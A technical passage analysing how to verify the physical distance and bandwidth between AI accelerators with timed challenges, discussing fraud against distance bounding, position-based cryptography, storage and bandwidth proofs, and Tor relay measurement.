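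A better defence for accelerators would keep the timed secret in the port's own circuit, where the chip's firmware can't read it. An owner who had taken over the firmware, but hadn't extracted the hardware's keys, then couldn't give the secret to the box. The manufacturer would have to build this circuit and protect it against an owner with physical access.

### Which frauds are possible in each case

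The verifier usually doesn't know which chip is compromised, so A and B should time each other, and both results should be required to pass. If either chip is honest, at least one measurement is genuine. This requires a second exchange and a timing circuit in every port.

| Trust case | Relay attack | Distance fraud | Distance hijacking | Terrorist fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chips honest | possible; defence: timing | impossible | impossible | impossible |
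| One compromised, key still inside it | possible; defence: timing by the honest chip | possible; defence: replies that depend on the challenge | possible; defence: identity in the hash | possible; defence: timed secret locked in the port |
| One compromised, key copied | unnecessary | unnecessary | unnecessary | possible; the accomplice has the key, so no defence |
| Both compromised | unnecessary | unnecessary | unnecessary | unnecessary |

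The owner can skip the frauds marked unnecessary, because a box with a copy of B's key can answer from beside A, and a compromised A will sign whatever time the owner chooses.

### Beating the assumed processing delay

The defences in the table also depend on correct assumptions about the hardware. The verifier subtracts an assumed minimum processing delay from the round-trip time, but a dishonest B may be faster than that minimum.

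In the latency budget for a 2 m cable, the electronics took 154 of the 174 ns. If decoding and buffering are divided equally between the chips, B's share is about 82 ns: 27 to collect the error-correction block, 45 to decode and buffer it, and 10 to prepare the reply. A compromised B with special hardware might need only 2 ns. The 80 ns saved would let it be 12 m further away and still appear to be within the 3 m limit.

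Clulow and colleagues describe how an attacker can save time in this way on radio links. Ordinary equipment waits for the end of a packet, tests its checksum, and then prepares a reply. An attacker's receiver can read each bit as it arrives and start sending the fixed opening of the reply before the whole challenge has arrived. Most of these packet formats include a good deal of delay that an attacker can eliminate, because engineers designed them for reliability and convenience.

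The defence is to subtract only the delay inside A and the least time that any B could need. An honest chip at the end of a 2 m cable would then get a bound of 15 m instead of 3 m. A manufacturer could recover some of the lost precision with a very fast reply circuit, which would leave a dishonest B less time to save.

Even an honest B may answer faster than expected if the owner speeds up its clock. Avoine and colleagues mention overclocking as a reason to keep heavy computation out of the timed phase. If all of B's 82 ns depended on its clock, and the clock ran 10 per cent fast, the owner would gain about 7 ns, or 1.1 m. An internal oscillator like the one that protects A's clock from being slowed could check that B's isn't running fast, but this adds a circuit to each chip, and the check may reject an honest chip if its tolerance is too tight.

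### Answering before a symbol is complete

A receiver can recognise a bit from an imperfect signal. It typically collects the signal for the whole length of a symbol, the unit that carries one or more bits, and then decides which value fits best. An attacker with a better receiver can recognise the value from the first part of the symbol. When sending, the attacker can start with a meaningless signal and then send the right value strongly at the end, and the intended receiver will still accept the symbol.

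*A Novel Demodulation Scheme for Secure and Reliable UWB Distance Bounding* (Rezaee, Singelee and Preneel, 2020) says that this early-detect, late-commit attack can gain up to twice the length of a symbol. This is a problem for long-range radio, where one bit may consist of many pulses. At 200 Gb/s, a symbol that carries two bits lasts 10 picoseconds, so the attack would gain only a few millimetres on an accelerator link.

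Shorter symbols are the simplest defence, but they carry less energy and cause more errors at long range. Rezaee and colleagues instead send several pulses per bit and hide the pattern with a random mask that only the two devices share. The receiver also applies stricter rules for accepting patterns. They calculate that, in one configuration, this reduces a relay's chance of getting a bit right from 0.5 to 0.0131, but the method lowers the data rate.

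Error correction creates a similar weakness on a much longer timescale. A receiver that repairs wrong bits can tolerate some being wrong on arrival, and an error-correction block on fast Ethernet lasts 27 ns, thousands of times longer than a symbol. Leaving the timed bits outside error correction removes this weakness but causes some exchanges to fail.

### Using a faster medium

A relay can also shorten a message's travel time. Clulow and colleagues give the example of devices that measure distance with ultrasound. Sound is about a million times slower than radio, so an attacker who forwards the messages by radio can make a distant device appear to be almost anywhere.

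The difference is much smaller for cables. Suppose the verifier allows 1,000 ns for the signal's round trip and assumes that it travels at two-thirds of the speed of light, or 0.2 m/ns. The verifier concludes that B is within 100 m. A relay whose signal travels at nearly 0.3 m/ns, for instance by microwave through air, can reach a device about 150 m away in the same time.

The relay's own equipment adds delay, which reduces this gain. If each of two boxes adds 5 ns in each direction, as in the earlier latency table, 980 ns remain and the relay reaches 147 m. On a 2 m cable, the boxes' delay equals the entire 20 ns round trip. A relay with these boxes breaks even only when it replaces 6 m of cable, so the faster medium matters more for links across a hall than inside a rack.

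Calculating the bound with the speed of light in a vacuum removes the gain but loosens the bound on an honest prover's cable.

### Errors between clock ticks

A digital clock counts in steps, but a signal can leave or arrive between them. Kanovich, Ban Kirigin and colleagues call the resulting error the "attack in-between-ticks" (*Time, Computational Complexity, and Probability in the Analysis of Distance-Bounding Protocols*, 2017). It can make a device look closer than it is, even if the device is honest and nobody is attacking.

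In their example, a simple processor sends the challenge in one clock cycle and records the time in the next. The challenge leaves at 0.6 ticks, but the processor records 1.5. The reply arrives at 5 ticks, and the processor records 5.5. The processor therefore measures a round trip of 4 ticks and accepts the device, although the true round trip took 4.4 ticks, which is over the limit of 4.

The error can reach a whole tick. On a 24 MHz processor, a tick lasts about 41 ns, which corresponds to just over 6 m. A counter in an accelerator port might run at 1 GHz, where a tick corresponds to 15 cm.

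Kanovich and colleagues had not yet analysed whether repeating the exchange reduces the problem. In the accelerator protocol, repetition would make it worse, because A keeps the shortest of thousands of results, and that is likely to be one where rounding made B look closest. A should therefore add a full tick to the shortest time before calculating the bound. This loosens the bound by 15 cm at 1 GHz, and by less with a faster counter.

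### Why colluders can fake a position

If the owner has copied the keys, better clocks and protocols don't help. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proves a general version of this. Several trusted verifiers at different places exchange timed messages with a device to check its claimed position, and the device has no secret key that others lack. Under these conditions, no protocol can prove the position against colluding adversaries.

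The proof describes an attack that works on every protocol:

1. Draw a sphere around P, small enough that no verifier is inside it. Let α be the time a signal takes from the surface to P.
2. Place a colluder wherever a straight line from a verifier to P crosses the sphere.
3. When a message from a verifier reaches its colluder, the colluder shares it with all the others. They all wait until 2α after it arrived, which is α after it would have reached P.
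4. Each colluder runs its own copy of the honest device's program, exactly α behind schedule, and replies only to the verifiers on its own line.

The replies leave α late but have α less distance to travel, so they arrive on time. The colluders can always share a message soon enough because no two points on the sphere are more than 2α apart. The verifiers see what they would see if an honest device were at P, although P is empty. The attack needs no more colluders than there are verifiers and doesn't require breaking encryption.

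This doesn't rule out timing proofs between honest accelerators, because they have keys as well as positions. Chandran and colleagues mention that their result can be avoided by giving each device secret information in tamper-proof hardware that nobody can clone. Accelerators with well-protected attestation keys come close to this, because a colluder without B's key can't run a copy of B.

The theorem matters once the key has been copied. Suppose an inspector surrounds a compromised B with trusted timing devices. Each measurement still shows that some copy of B's key is within the measured distance. But the copies may be in several boxes, so the measurements together can't show that the accelerator, or any other device, is at the claimed point.

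The theorem assumes that the verifiers have clocks they can trust. If both accelerators are compromised and do their own timing, the owner controls both clocks, so even the individual distance bounds are worthless.

### A burst too large to keep

The attack depends on colluders being able to keep and share everything they receive. Chandran and colleagues therefore studied colluders who can't, an assumption called bounded storage or, in the full version of the paper, bounded retrieval. The verifiers send far more random data than the colluders can retain, and the colluders can pass on only what they have retained.

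In the simplest protocol, P lies on a line between two verifiers. The first sends a very long random string and the second sends a short key, timed so that both reach P at the same moment. In one version, the key specifies which bits of the string to read. An honest device at P therefore needs very little memory to pick out those bits and send them to the first verifier.

A colluder between the first verifier and P receives the string before the key, so it doesn't know which bits to keep. A colluder on the other side of P gets the key earlier but receives the string too late to return an answer in time. Suppose the colluders can keep half of the string and the key selects 64 bits at random. They know each selected bit with probability 1/2 and can otherwise guess it, so their chance of getting all 64 right is (3/4)^64, about one in 99 million. The actual proof also covers colluders who compress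 or combine the data. In three dimensions, the protocol needs four verifiers, with P inside the pyramid they form.

Later work questions the assumptions. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) calls the setting relatively hard to justify in practice. *Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017) points out that the security proofs also assume an adversary can't compute joint functions of its inputs, which is a strong restriction on a capable attacker.

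Quantum signals might also prevent collusion, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. *The Garden-Hose Game* (2011) explains that the attack on classical protocols relies on keeping information while also sharing it. But colluders can defeat quantum protocols too if they prepare enough pairs of entangled, or quantum-linked, particles in advance. The survey *Quantum Cryptography Beyond Quantum Key Distribution* (2015) reports that a number of pairs exponential in the length of the messages is enough. That may be far more than a real attacker could prepare, but accelerator ports send ordinary bits, so a quantum test would need separate equipment.

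Limited storage is an especially doubtful assumption in a data centre. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory and, by NVIDIA's current figure, can receive 1,500 GB/s over NVLink, so it could store 0.19 seconds of incoming traffic at the full rate. The 72 GPUs in a rack could together store nearly 14 seconds of one GPU's incoming traffic without using any disks.

Data bursts can test bandwidth because they make forwarding harder for the owner: a burst sent to another building has to fit through whatever connection runs there. The test wouldn't stop a colluder that stored the whole burst locally, so a pass would show at most that something with a fast port and a large memory was nearby. When both accelerators are compromised, showing even that requires the verifier to install its own equipment to send the bursts and time the answers.

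## Proving bandwidth with timed data challenges

A distance-bounding test sends only a few bytes at a time, so two chips can pass it over a link with far less bandwidth than training needs. A timed bandwidth challenge tests capacity directly. One chip sends the other a large amount of unpredictable data, and the second chip must return, before a deadline, an answer that depends on all of it. The closest experiments come from cloud storage and internet access, so the accelerator version described here still needs testing.

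### The protocol

A and B first authenticate each other and agree on a session key. The challenge then runs as follows:

1. A and B derive a fresh digest key from the session key.
2. A starts a timer and sends *N* unpredictable bits over the link, computing a keyed digest of them as they leave.
3. B computes the same digest as the bits arrive, and returns it.
4. A stops the timer, and accepts if the digest matches its own and arrived within time *T*.
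5. A signs a report containing *N*, the measured time, B's identity, the port number and the verifier's nonce.

A keyed digest is a short number, typically 128 bits long, computed from the data and a secret key. Nobody can compute it without both. B returns only the digest, so the return path needs almost no capacity, and the test measures bandwidth in one direction. The chips swap roles to measure the other direction.

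B must use the key from the first bit of the calculation. If B instead hashed the data and then applied the key to the 32-byte result, a compromised B could have a helper beside A do the hashing and send B only those 32 bytes. Using the key from the start prevents this, provided the key cannot leave B's port, as in the defence against terrorist fraud.

### Deriving the bound

Draw an imaginary boundary that separates A from B and cuts every route between them. Let *C* be the total rate at which data can cross it from A's side to B's. Some of the time *T* is unavailable for the transfer, because signals take time to travel and B needs a moment to finish the digest. Let *t*_0 be the least possible value of this fixed overhead. If all but *k* bits of the challenge cross the boundary, then

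*N* − *k* ≤ *C*(*T* − *t*_0).

Someone on B's side has to guess the *k* missing bits, and succeeds with probability 2^−*k*. An attacker can also guess a 128-bit digest outright with probability 2^−128, so there is nothing to gain from guessing more than 128 bits of data. That is a negligible part of a large challenge, which leaves

*C* ≥ *N*/(*T* − *t*_0), very nearly.

This holds for every boundary that separates A from all devices with the digest key. If the owner has copied the key into a box beside A, the test measures the path to that box.

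Overestimating *t*_0 would make the path look faster than it is, so zero is again the safe choice, and here it barely changes the bound. If 90 GB takes 100 ms, the bound is 900 GB/s with *t*_0 at zero and 900.02 GB/s with *t*_0 at 2 microseconds. Ordinary software can time an interval this long. Tampering with A's clock is also harder to conceal, because the owner would have to run it at a quarter of its proper speed to make a 400 ms transfer look like 100 ms.

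### A 90 GB challenge on Rubin

NVIDIA's launch figures for a Rubin GPU come to 1,800 GB/s over NVLink and 200 GB/s over the network in each direction. The NVLink figure is lower and the network figure is higher in the September 2026 listing.

| Path | At launch, each way | Time for 90 GB | Current listing, each way | Time for 90 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink 6 | 1,800 GB/s | 50 ms | 1,500 GB/s | 60 ms |
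| Network | 200 GB/s | 450 ms | 225 GB/s | 400 ms |

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) lists the network card at 1.6 TB/s, which is eight times too high, apparently because it uses terabytes instead of terabits. Anyone who relied on that figure would expect the network to be almost as fast as NVLink and conclude that the test couldn't work.

An hourly challenge takes up about 0.0014 per cent of the link's time at the launch speed, or 0.0017 per cent at the current speed. The verifier could also divide the data into ninety bursts of 1 GB and send them at unpredictable times. The link would be busy for the same total time, but the owner would have only about 40 seconds between tests, on average, to rearrange anything. Each burst would take 0.67 ms over NVLink and 4.4 ms over the network, a difference that is still easy to measure.

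The deadline, *T*, is hard to set because a short one can fail an honest link. If *T* is 100 ms, passing requires at least 900 GB/s, four times what the network can carry. But an honest link has to reach 60 per cent of its listed speed to pass, and the Blackwell system in *The Serialized Bridge* reached only 57 per cent in confidential mode. A Rubin link that reached the same percentage would take 106 ms and fail. The verifier would need measurements from honest Rubin systems before choosing *T*.

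### What the chips must do at full speed

At 1,500 GB/s, A has to produce 12 trillion unpredictable bits per second. Physical noise sources on a chip are far slower, so A would take a short random seed from a noise source and expand it with a cipher such as AES. AES produces 16 bytes at a time, so this requires about 94 billion AES operations per second, or 47 circuits that each complete one operation per cycle at 2 GHz.

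Encrypting a link at full speed takes the same amount of work. AES-GCM encrypts data by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, so an engine that encrypts a long run of zeros outputs that stream. Blackwell has such engines in NVLink, and StorageReview describes Rubin's NVLink traffic as encrypted too. The encryption engines in the network cards would be too slow. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) gives their limit as 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s), a fifteenth of the NVLink rate.

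Computing the digest is a bigger problem. A simple circuit for SHA-256, a standard hash function, processes about one byte per clock cycle, so B would need about 750 such circuits running at 2 GHz. The part of AES-GCM that computes authentication tags is much faster, but it produces a separate tag for each packet. B could hash these tags together instead of hashing the data. If each 256-byte packet had a 16-byte tag, B would have one-sixteenth as much to hash.

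However, B can't use the tags that arrive with the packets. A compromised B could have a helper beside A forward only the tags, which would cut the data sent to B by a factor of 16. Instead, B's port would have to compute a second set of tags, under a key that A also has, and neither chip would send them. This probably requires new circuitry, or at least a second pass through the existing engines.

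If both chips are honest, a simpler test is enough. B's port already rejects any packet with a wrong tag and counts the ones it accepts, so B could sign the number of valid packets that arrived during the test. A relay can't forge valid packets without the session key. NVIDIA would have to expose the count in a signed report, but the encryption hardware wouldn't need to change.

A Rubin GPU's memory is fast enough for the challenge. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* lists its memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s, so reading or writing the challenge at 1.5 TB/s would use about 7 per cent of it. Storing 90 GB would take up nearly a third of the GPU's 288 GB, which a running job may not be able to spare, but computing the digest as the data passes through avoids storing it.

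### If the seed leaks

A challenge expanded from a 32-byte seed contains only 32 bytes of information. If the owner learns the seed and sends it to a compromised B, B can generate all 90 GB itself and return the right digest. Any internet connection could carry the seed in time, so the test would measure how fast B can run AES instead of the bandwidth of the link.

Frequently replacing the seed doesn't help much against an owner who can read the generator continuously. With a new 32-byte seed every microsecond, the owner would only have to send B 32 MB/s. The generator therefore has to be inside hardware that neither the driver nor the chip's firmware can read, and A has to erase each seed after use.

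Instead of using a seed, A could collect physical noise in advance. Gathering 90 GB in an hour requires only 25 MB/s. But A would have to store the data in memory, where an owner who could read it would have up to an hour to copy it to B over an ordinary network. Collecting noise in advance is worthwhile only if A's memory is better protected than its seed generator.

An honest B doesn't know the seed and computes its digest only from the data it receives. If the seed leaked, the owner could still regenerate the data in a box beside B and send it to B over a short cable. If A encrypts the challenge for B, the owner would also need the session key.

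### Several slow paths at once

The derivation adds up the bandwidth of every route across the boundary, so the owner can pass by using enough slow routes at once. If A and B are in different racks, A can send a fifth of the data through its own network connection and the rest over NVLink to four neighbours, each of which forwards a fifth through its own network connection. At the listed speeds, the five connections carry 1,125 GB/s, and the 90 GB arrives in 80 ms. With seven connections, the data would arrive slightly sooner than over a direct NVLink path.

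Diverting the data is easy if software runs the test, because the owner's software decides where the data goes. If the port hardware runs the test, the owner has to divert the packets after they leave accelerator A, using a compromised switch or relay equipment that can handle the full rate. This extra difficulty is an advantage of testing in the port, but both tests give the same bound on capacity.

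A stricter deadline can at least force some of the data through A's scale-up ports, if the required rate exceeds the combined capacity of A's other exits. For a Rubin GPU, a cautious estimate of that capacity is 1,253 GB/s: 225 for the network, 128 for PCIe and 900 for NVLink-C2C, assuming one GPU can use the module's entire connection to the host. The true total may be lower, because some of these routes may share the same wires. Exceeding 1,253 GB/s means transferring 90 GB in less than 72 ms. A perfect link takes 60 ms, so few genuine links are likely to be fast enough to pass.

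### If an honest link is busy

Congestion can make a real link fail the challenge. If a training job is using 60 per cent of a 1,500 GB/s link, the challenge gets the remaining 600 GB/s, takes 150 ms and misses a 100 ms deadline. If the GPUs connect through a switch, traffic from other GPUs to B can also delay the challenge, even when A is otherwise idle.

The port could hold back other traffic during the test. A 60 ms pause is short compared with a training step of several seconds, and 1 GB bursts would need pauses of less than a millisecond. The chips can also retry. Retrying doesn't help a cheater with too slow a path, because a path that takes 400 ms to carry the data will take 400 ms every time.

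Like a slow reply, a failed challenge is not evidence that two chips lack a fast connection, because the owner can cause congestion deliberately.

### The same relay under a latency test

Suppose the owner places a relay box at each end of the link and joins the boxes with fibre that carries the full 1,500 GB/s. Under the assumptions in the earlier latency table, two boxes and an extra 498 m of fibre add 5,000 ns to a round trip. This raises the round trip in a latency test from 174 ns to 5,174 ns, which even software timing should detect, but raises the total time of the bandwidth challenge only from 60 ms to 60.005 ms.

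A relay with a single low-bandwidth link gives the opposite result. The table uses the same assumed delays, the current link speeds and a 100 ms deadline.

| Path used instead of the direct link | Latency test | 90 GB challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Two relay boxes and 498 m of full-speed fibre | exposed, 5,000 ns added | hidden, 60.005 ms |
| Network connections of five GPUs | exposed, at least 2,000 ns added | hidden, 80 ms |
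| Network connection of one GPU | exposed, at least 2,000 ns added | exposed, 400 ms |
| One relay box and a single 200 Gb/s wire | exposed only by timing in the port, 20 ns added | exposed, 3.6 s |

The bandwidth challenge proves how much data the link can carry, but not how the accelerators are wired together. With 40 ms to spare before the deadline, B could be 4,000 km away, connected by a large enough bundle of fibre. Matching NVLink's 12 Tb/s would take thirty 400 Gb/s channels in each direction, plus equipment to translate the signals. A government might pay for all that, but a cloud provider trying to save money on NVLink hardware wouldn't.

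Latency measurements are the right tool for detecting an inserted device. *Network Path Integrity Verification Using Deterministic Delay Measurements* proposes this use for networks that span several buildings, where an attacker may have planted a device on the cable.

A much shorter burst makes the bandwidth challenge sensitive to distance as well. At 1,500 GB/s, 1.5 MB takes 1 microsecond, and the electronics and cable in the latency budget add 0.17 microseconds. If the verifier requires 900 GB/s, the deadline is 1.67 microseconds, and the remaining 0.5 microseconds allows for only about 50 m of extra fibre. With a burst this short, however, the port has to compute the digest and time the exchange itself, and half a microsecond of queuing makes a genuine link fail. A known switch on the path would also use up some of the margin.

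### Counting disk drives by the clock

*How to Tell if Your Cloud Files Are Vulnerable to Drive Crashes* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) applies the same reasoning to cloud storage. Its protocol, RAFT (Remote Assessment of Fault Tolerance), lets a customer check that a file would survive a hard drive failure. The provider has to show that it has spread the file, with some redundancy, over several drives. The test works because drives working in parallel can fetch scattered blocks faster than one drive can.

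The customer and provider agree on which blocks belong on which drive. In each step, the server has to read one block from every drive, and the contents of those blocks determine which ones it must read next, so it can't read the blocks in a more efficient order. At the end, it returns a single hash of everything it read, and the customer checks the hash and how long the response took.

Bowers and colleagues compared an honest server that used three drives with a cheating one that used two. For a 1 GB file and 175 steps, the honest server took roughly a second and the cheating one took almost 400 ms longer. This gap exceeded the variation in internet delay, which they put at up to 300 ms. For a 10 MB file they couldn't tell the servers apart, because the file fitted in the drives' own fast memory.

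They also tried a simplified test on Mozy, a commercial backup service. Mozy returned 500 random blocks of a 64 GB file in 2.449 seconds, including the delay over the internet, while a single high-performance drive in the laboratory took 3.451 seconds to read the same number. They concluded that Mozy was spreading files over at least two drives. This assumes that Mozy had no drive much faster than theirs, and a system architect at the company had told them that it used only rotating disks.

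RAFT doesn't work against a malicious provider. Such a provider could encrypt every block and keep the key on one extra drive. The response times would barely change, but the file would be lost if that drive failed. Bowers and colleagues therefore claim protection only against providers that cheat to save money. They also assume these providers won't buy flash storage to beat the test, because flash then cost more than $2 per gigabyte and hard drives about 7 cents. The accelerator challenge has the same weakness, because it shows that enough capacity exists but not how the owner has arranged it.

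### Bandwidth claims by dishonest hosts

Most tools for measuring internet bandwidth send much less data than this. In the packet-pair technique, the verifier sends two large packets back to back. The slowest link on the path spreads them apart, and dividing the packet size by the gap gives that link's bandwidth. For example, a gap of 120 microseconds between 1,500-byte packets means 100 Mb/s. In the one-packet technique, the verifier sends single packets of different sizes and calculates the bandwidth from how much longer the large ones take.

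Karame, Gubler and Čapkun (2009), in *On the Security of Bottleneck Bandwidth Estimation Techniques*, showed that a dishonest host can defeat both the one-packet and packet-pair techniques. Against the one-packet technique, the host delays its replies to small packets, so that large ones seem to take hardly any longer. In their experiment, a host with a 10 Mb/s connection passed as having 100 Mb/s. Against the packet-pair technique, the host waits until both packets have arrived, then sends two small replies with any gap it chooses.

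As part of their remedy, Karame and colleagues send unpredictable packets and require replies that depend on the contents, as in distance bounding. If the host must also send large packets back, they queue at its slow link, so it can't exaggerate its upload speed unless it sends the two packets of a pair by different routes. They think this attack is unlikely to work on the internet, because the attacker would need accurate knowledge of network conditions. But the owner of a data centre has that knowledge and also controls the routes.

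Packet pairs would also be hard to time on an accelerator link. At 1,500 GB/s, the gap between two 1,500-byte packets is 1 ns, a single tick of a 1 GHz counter. Sending a larger block of data avoids this problem. Karame and colleagues found that a host can't exaggerate its bandwidth when measured this way, and that 50 to 100 KB was enough for a rough estimate on a 0.8 Mb/s connection. They doubt that any exchange between the two ends alone can rule out deliberate delay, so they suggest that trusted routers near the host measure its link and sign the result. A trusted switch could do the same for accelerators.

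### Proof of Backhaul

*Proof of Backhaul* (Sheng, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) describes the most developed protocol of this kind. It measures the internet connections of wireless access points, whose owners are paid for providing good service. Several computers, called challengers, send signed packets to the access point at the same time, and the access point returns a short hash of what it received. Each challenger checks its own share and reports how long the exchange took. The verifier uses the median of the reported times.

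With ten challengers and a test lasting 100 ms, the protocol measured a 250 Mb/s connection as 246 Mb/s and a 1,000 Mb/s connection as 921 Mb/s. Each challenger needed a tenth of the bandwidth of the connection under test. The error was larger at the higher speed partly because hashing took about 10 ms on a single-core machine. At that rate, hashing 90 GB would take more than a minute, so an accelerator couldn't rely on the same software.

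The protocol accounts for corrupt challengers. A corrupt challenger can give the access point its signing key, which lets the access point generate the packets itself, or it can send the packets over another, faster line. If *f* of the *n* challengers are corrupt and each sends *k* packets, up to *fk* packets may never cross the measured connection. The verifier compensates by multiplying the measured bandwidth by (*n* − 2*f*)/(*n* − *f*). Sheng and colleagues prove that this correction prevents a dishonest access point from inflating its result, provided fewer than a third of the challengers are corrupt.

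In a test with two corrupt challengers out of ten, the correction factor was 0.75. Cheating over a faster line raised the measurement of a 250 Mb/s connection to 331.5 Mb/s, and the correction brought it back to about 249 Mb/s. Even with no attack, this protection lowers the bandwidth that the protocol guarantees for an honest access point to 184 of its 250 Mb/s.

The proof assumes that packets from honest challengers can reach the access point only through the connection being measured. That is often reasonable on the internet, but a data centre's owner can reroute an honest chip's packets over any cable. The calculation would therefore still give the total capacity of all routes for accelerators.

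Using several challengers could help when A may be compromised. If ten neighbours sent B random data at once, B would need all ten seeds to fake the whole challenge. The test would measure B's total incoming bandwidth from the group instead of its link with A, but that may be enough for a verifier who wants to know whether B belongs to a pod.

Sheng and colleagues also tried to account for other traffic by repeating the test at steadily higher rates until it no longer finished in time. With 220 Mb/s free, they measured 219.65 Mb/s, but with 90 Mb/s free, they measured 104.15 Mb/s. They suspect that the challenge displaced some of the other traffic. A challenge on a shared accelerator link could similarly overstate the free capacity, but the figure would still be a valid lower bound on what the path can carry.

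## Lessons from measuring Tor relay bandwidth

Tor, a volunteer-run anonymity network, is the longest-studied case of measuring capacity that someone wants to misreport. A user's Tor software sends traffic through three servers in a row, so that no single server has both the user's address and the address of the site they are visiting. Tor calls these servers relays, but they forward traffic openly, unlike the boxes in a relay attack. More than 7,000 relays serve about two million people a day. Their speeds vary widely, so the software has to send more traffic to the fast ones.

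Tor's software picks each relay with a probability roughly proportional to its bandwidth, so an operator who overstates a relay's bandwidth gets more traffic. This helps anyone trying to identify users, because whoever runs both the first and the last relay on a path can match the traffic at the two ends.

### Unchecked self-reports

At first, relays reported their own bandwidth and nobody checked. Bauer, McCoy and colleagues (2007), in *Low-Resource Routing Attacks Against Tor*, set up a private Tor network of 60 honest relays and added six malicious ones. Each malicious relay advertised 1.5 MB/s but could carry only 20 KB/s. Together the six provided 0.76 per cent of the network's bandwidth but claimed about 36 per cent. They ended up at both ends of more than 46 per cent of the 13,568 paths, compared with an expected 0.7 per cent if users had chosen relays without regard to bandwidth.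 Part of the gain came because malicious relays could drop a path's traffic when they didn't hold both ends, which made the user's software build a new path.

Even honest self-reports can be wrong. A Tor relay estimates its capacity from the highest rate it sustained for ten seconds during the past five days, so a relay with few users reports too little. *FlashFlow* (Traudt, Jansen and Johnson, 2020) describes an experiment in August 2019 that flooded each relay in the live network with traffic for 20 seconds. The network's total reported capacity rose by about 200 Gbit/s, or roughly 50 per cent. Similarly, an honest traffic counter on an accelerator shows how much traffic a link has carried, which may be less than it can carry.

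### Tests that a relay can recognise

Tor's first measuring system, TorFlow, downloads a file through two relays at a time and compares the speed with the network average. It then calculates each relay's weight, which determines how often users choose it:

weight = self-reported bandwidth × (measured speed / average measured speed).

A relay that advertises 100 MB/s but downloads at half the average speed gets a weight of 50. If it advertises 200 MB/s, the weight doubles, so operators still benefit from overstating their bandwidth.

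The tests are also easy to recognise, because they use two relays instead of three and come from computers with publicly known addresses. An operator can therefore serve the tests and drop all other traffic. *PeerFlow* (Johnson, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) simulated a relay that did this while also exaggerating its bandwidth. The traffic it carried fell from 22.5 to 0.2 MiB/s, while its share of the total weight rose from 7 to 11 per cent. Its weight per unit of bandwidth used thus rose by a factor of 177, which the paper calls the inflation factor. At that rate, an attacker with 1 per cent of Tor's bandwidth could attract 64 per cent of its connections.

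TorFlow didn't check what it downloaded either, so the last relay on the path could save even more bandwidth by sending back a short, made-up file.

In 2018, Tor began to introduce TorFlow's successor, the Simple Bandwidth Scanner (sbws). It requests random portions of a 1 GB file over an encrypted connection, adjusts their size until each takes five to ten seconds, and then times five downloads. But its tests still use two relays and known addresses, and adding a third relay wouldn't hide them, according to *TorMult* by Sendner, Stang and colleagues (2023). Their classifier used packet headers and timing to recognise tests over three relays. It had an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of 99 per cent and took less than half a millisecond.

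### Asking the other relays

Another approach is to have relays measure each other in the course of their normal work. In EigenSpeed, a system by Snader and Borisov, in *EigenSpeed*, each relay records the speed of its connections with the others and reports the results to a central authority. A relay's weight is the average of the speeds reported for it, and each report counts in proportion to the reporter's own weight. If *T* is the table of speeds, with each row scaled to add up to 1, the authority looks for a list of weights *v* that satisfies

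*v* = *vT*.

It starts the calculation from a few trusted relays. It uses the lower of the two speeds that a pair of relays report for each other, so that one relay can't inflate the result by itself.

That precaution fails if both relays lie. Johnson and colleagues modelled attackers who gave the trusted relays good service, gave other honest relays none, and reported enormous speeds among themselves without sending any data. The attackers' share of the weight was between 7.4 and 28.1 times their share of the bandwidth. In one case, where a fifth of the honest relays were trusted, attackers with 3.7 per cent of the bandwidth got 79.5 per cent of the weight. In another attack, they needed at most 3 per cent of the bandwidth to get EigenSpeed to exclude up to a fifth of the honest relays by making them look dishonest.

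PeerFlow, the replacement that Johnson and colleagues proposed, counts bytes instead of measuring speeds. Each measuring relay scales up its count according to how often users choose it. For example, if users choose a measuring relay for 1 per cent of middle positions, and it exchanges 2 GB with relay R in that position, the measuring relay estimates R's total at 200 GB. The authorities discard the highest and lowest estimates and combine the rest. Estimates from relays that have carried more traffic count for more, so an attacker has to use real bandwidth to gain influence.

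With no trusted relays, an attacker with up to 4 per cent of Tor's capacity can inflate its weight by a factor of less than 4.6. If trusted relays carry a fraction *τ* of the traffic, the limit is 2/*τ*, or 10 when *τ* is 20 per cent. Relays add random noise to their counts so that nobody can use the counts to trace a user's route. This makes measurement slow, because relays must collect enough traffic for the noise not to matter. Traudt and colleagues estimate that measuring the largest 96.8 per cent of relays takes 14 days.

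### Loading a relay from several sides

FlashFlow returns to measuring relays from outside, but does so openly. Several computers, called measurers, send random data to one relay as fast as they can for 30 seconds. The relay has to decrypt each cell, Tor's 514-byte unit of data, and send it back. The measurers' combined capacity must be well above the relay's, or the test would measure their limit instead.

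Checking every returned cell would take too much computation, so the measurers check each one with probability *p*, for example one in 100,000. A relay that forges *k* replies escapes detection with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 250 Mbit/s, a relay returns about 1.8 million cells in 30 seconds. If it forged all of them, it would escape detection in about one in 80 million tests. If it forged a tenth of them, it would escape in about one in six. Spot checks can therefore catch large-scale forgery in a single test, but may need several tests to catch small exaggerations.

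The relay can keep serving ordinary users during the test, but their traffic may make up at most a quarter of the total. The relay reports this traffic itself, so a dishonest operator can overstate it. Suppose a relay can carry 300 Mbit/s. Its operator can drop all users, devote the full 300 to the test and report another 100 of user traffic, so FlashFlow credits the relay with 400. FlashFlow's inflation limit of 1.33 comes from this false report, which would be impossible if the test allowed no user traffic.

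Traudt and colleagues tested FlashFlow over the internet on a relay they set to various speeds, from 10 Mbit/s up to the machine's maximum of about 890 Mbit/s. In 95 per cent of tests, the result was within 11 per cent of the true capacity. In a simulation, three measurers with 1 Gbit/s each measured all of the network's roughly 6,400 relays in five hours.

| System | Source of the measurements | Inflation | Time for the whole network |
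|---|---|---|---|
| TorFlow | test downloads and self-reports | 177 times, in a simulated attack | at least 2 days |
| EigenSpeed | speeds reported by other relays | 21.5 times, in a modelled attack with 20% of relays trusted | 1 day |
| PeerFlow | bytes counted by other relays | at most 10 times, with 20% trusted | 14 days, for the largest 96.8% of relays |
| FlashFlow | several outside measurers | at most 1.33 times | 5 hours |

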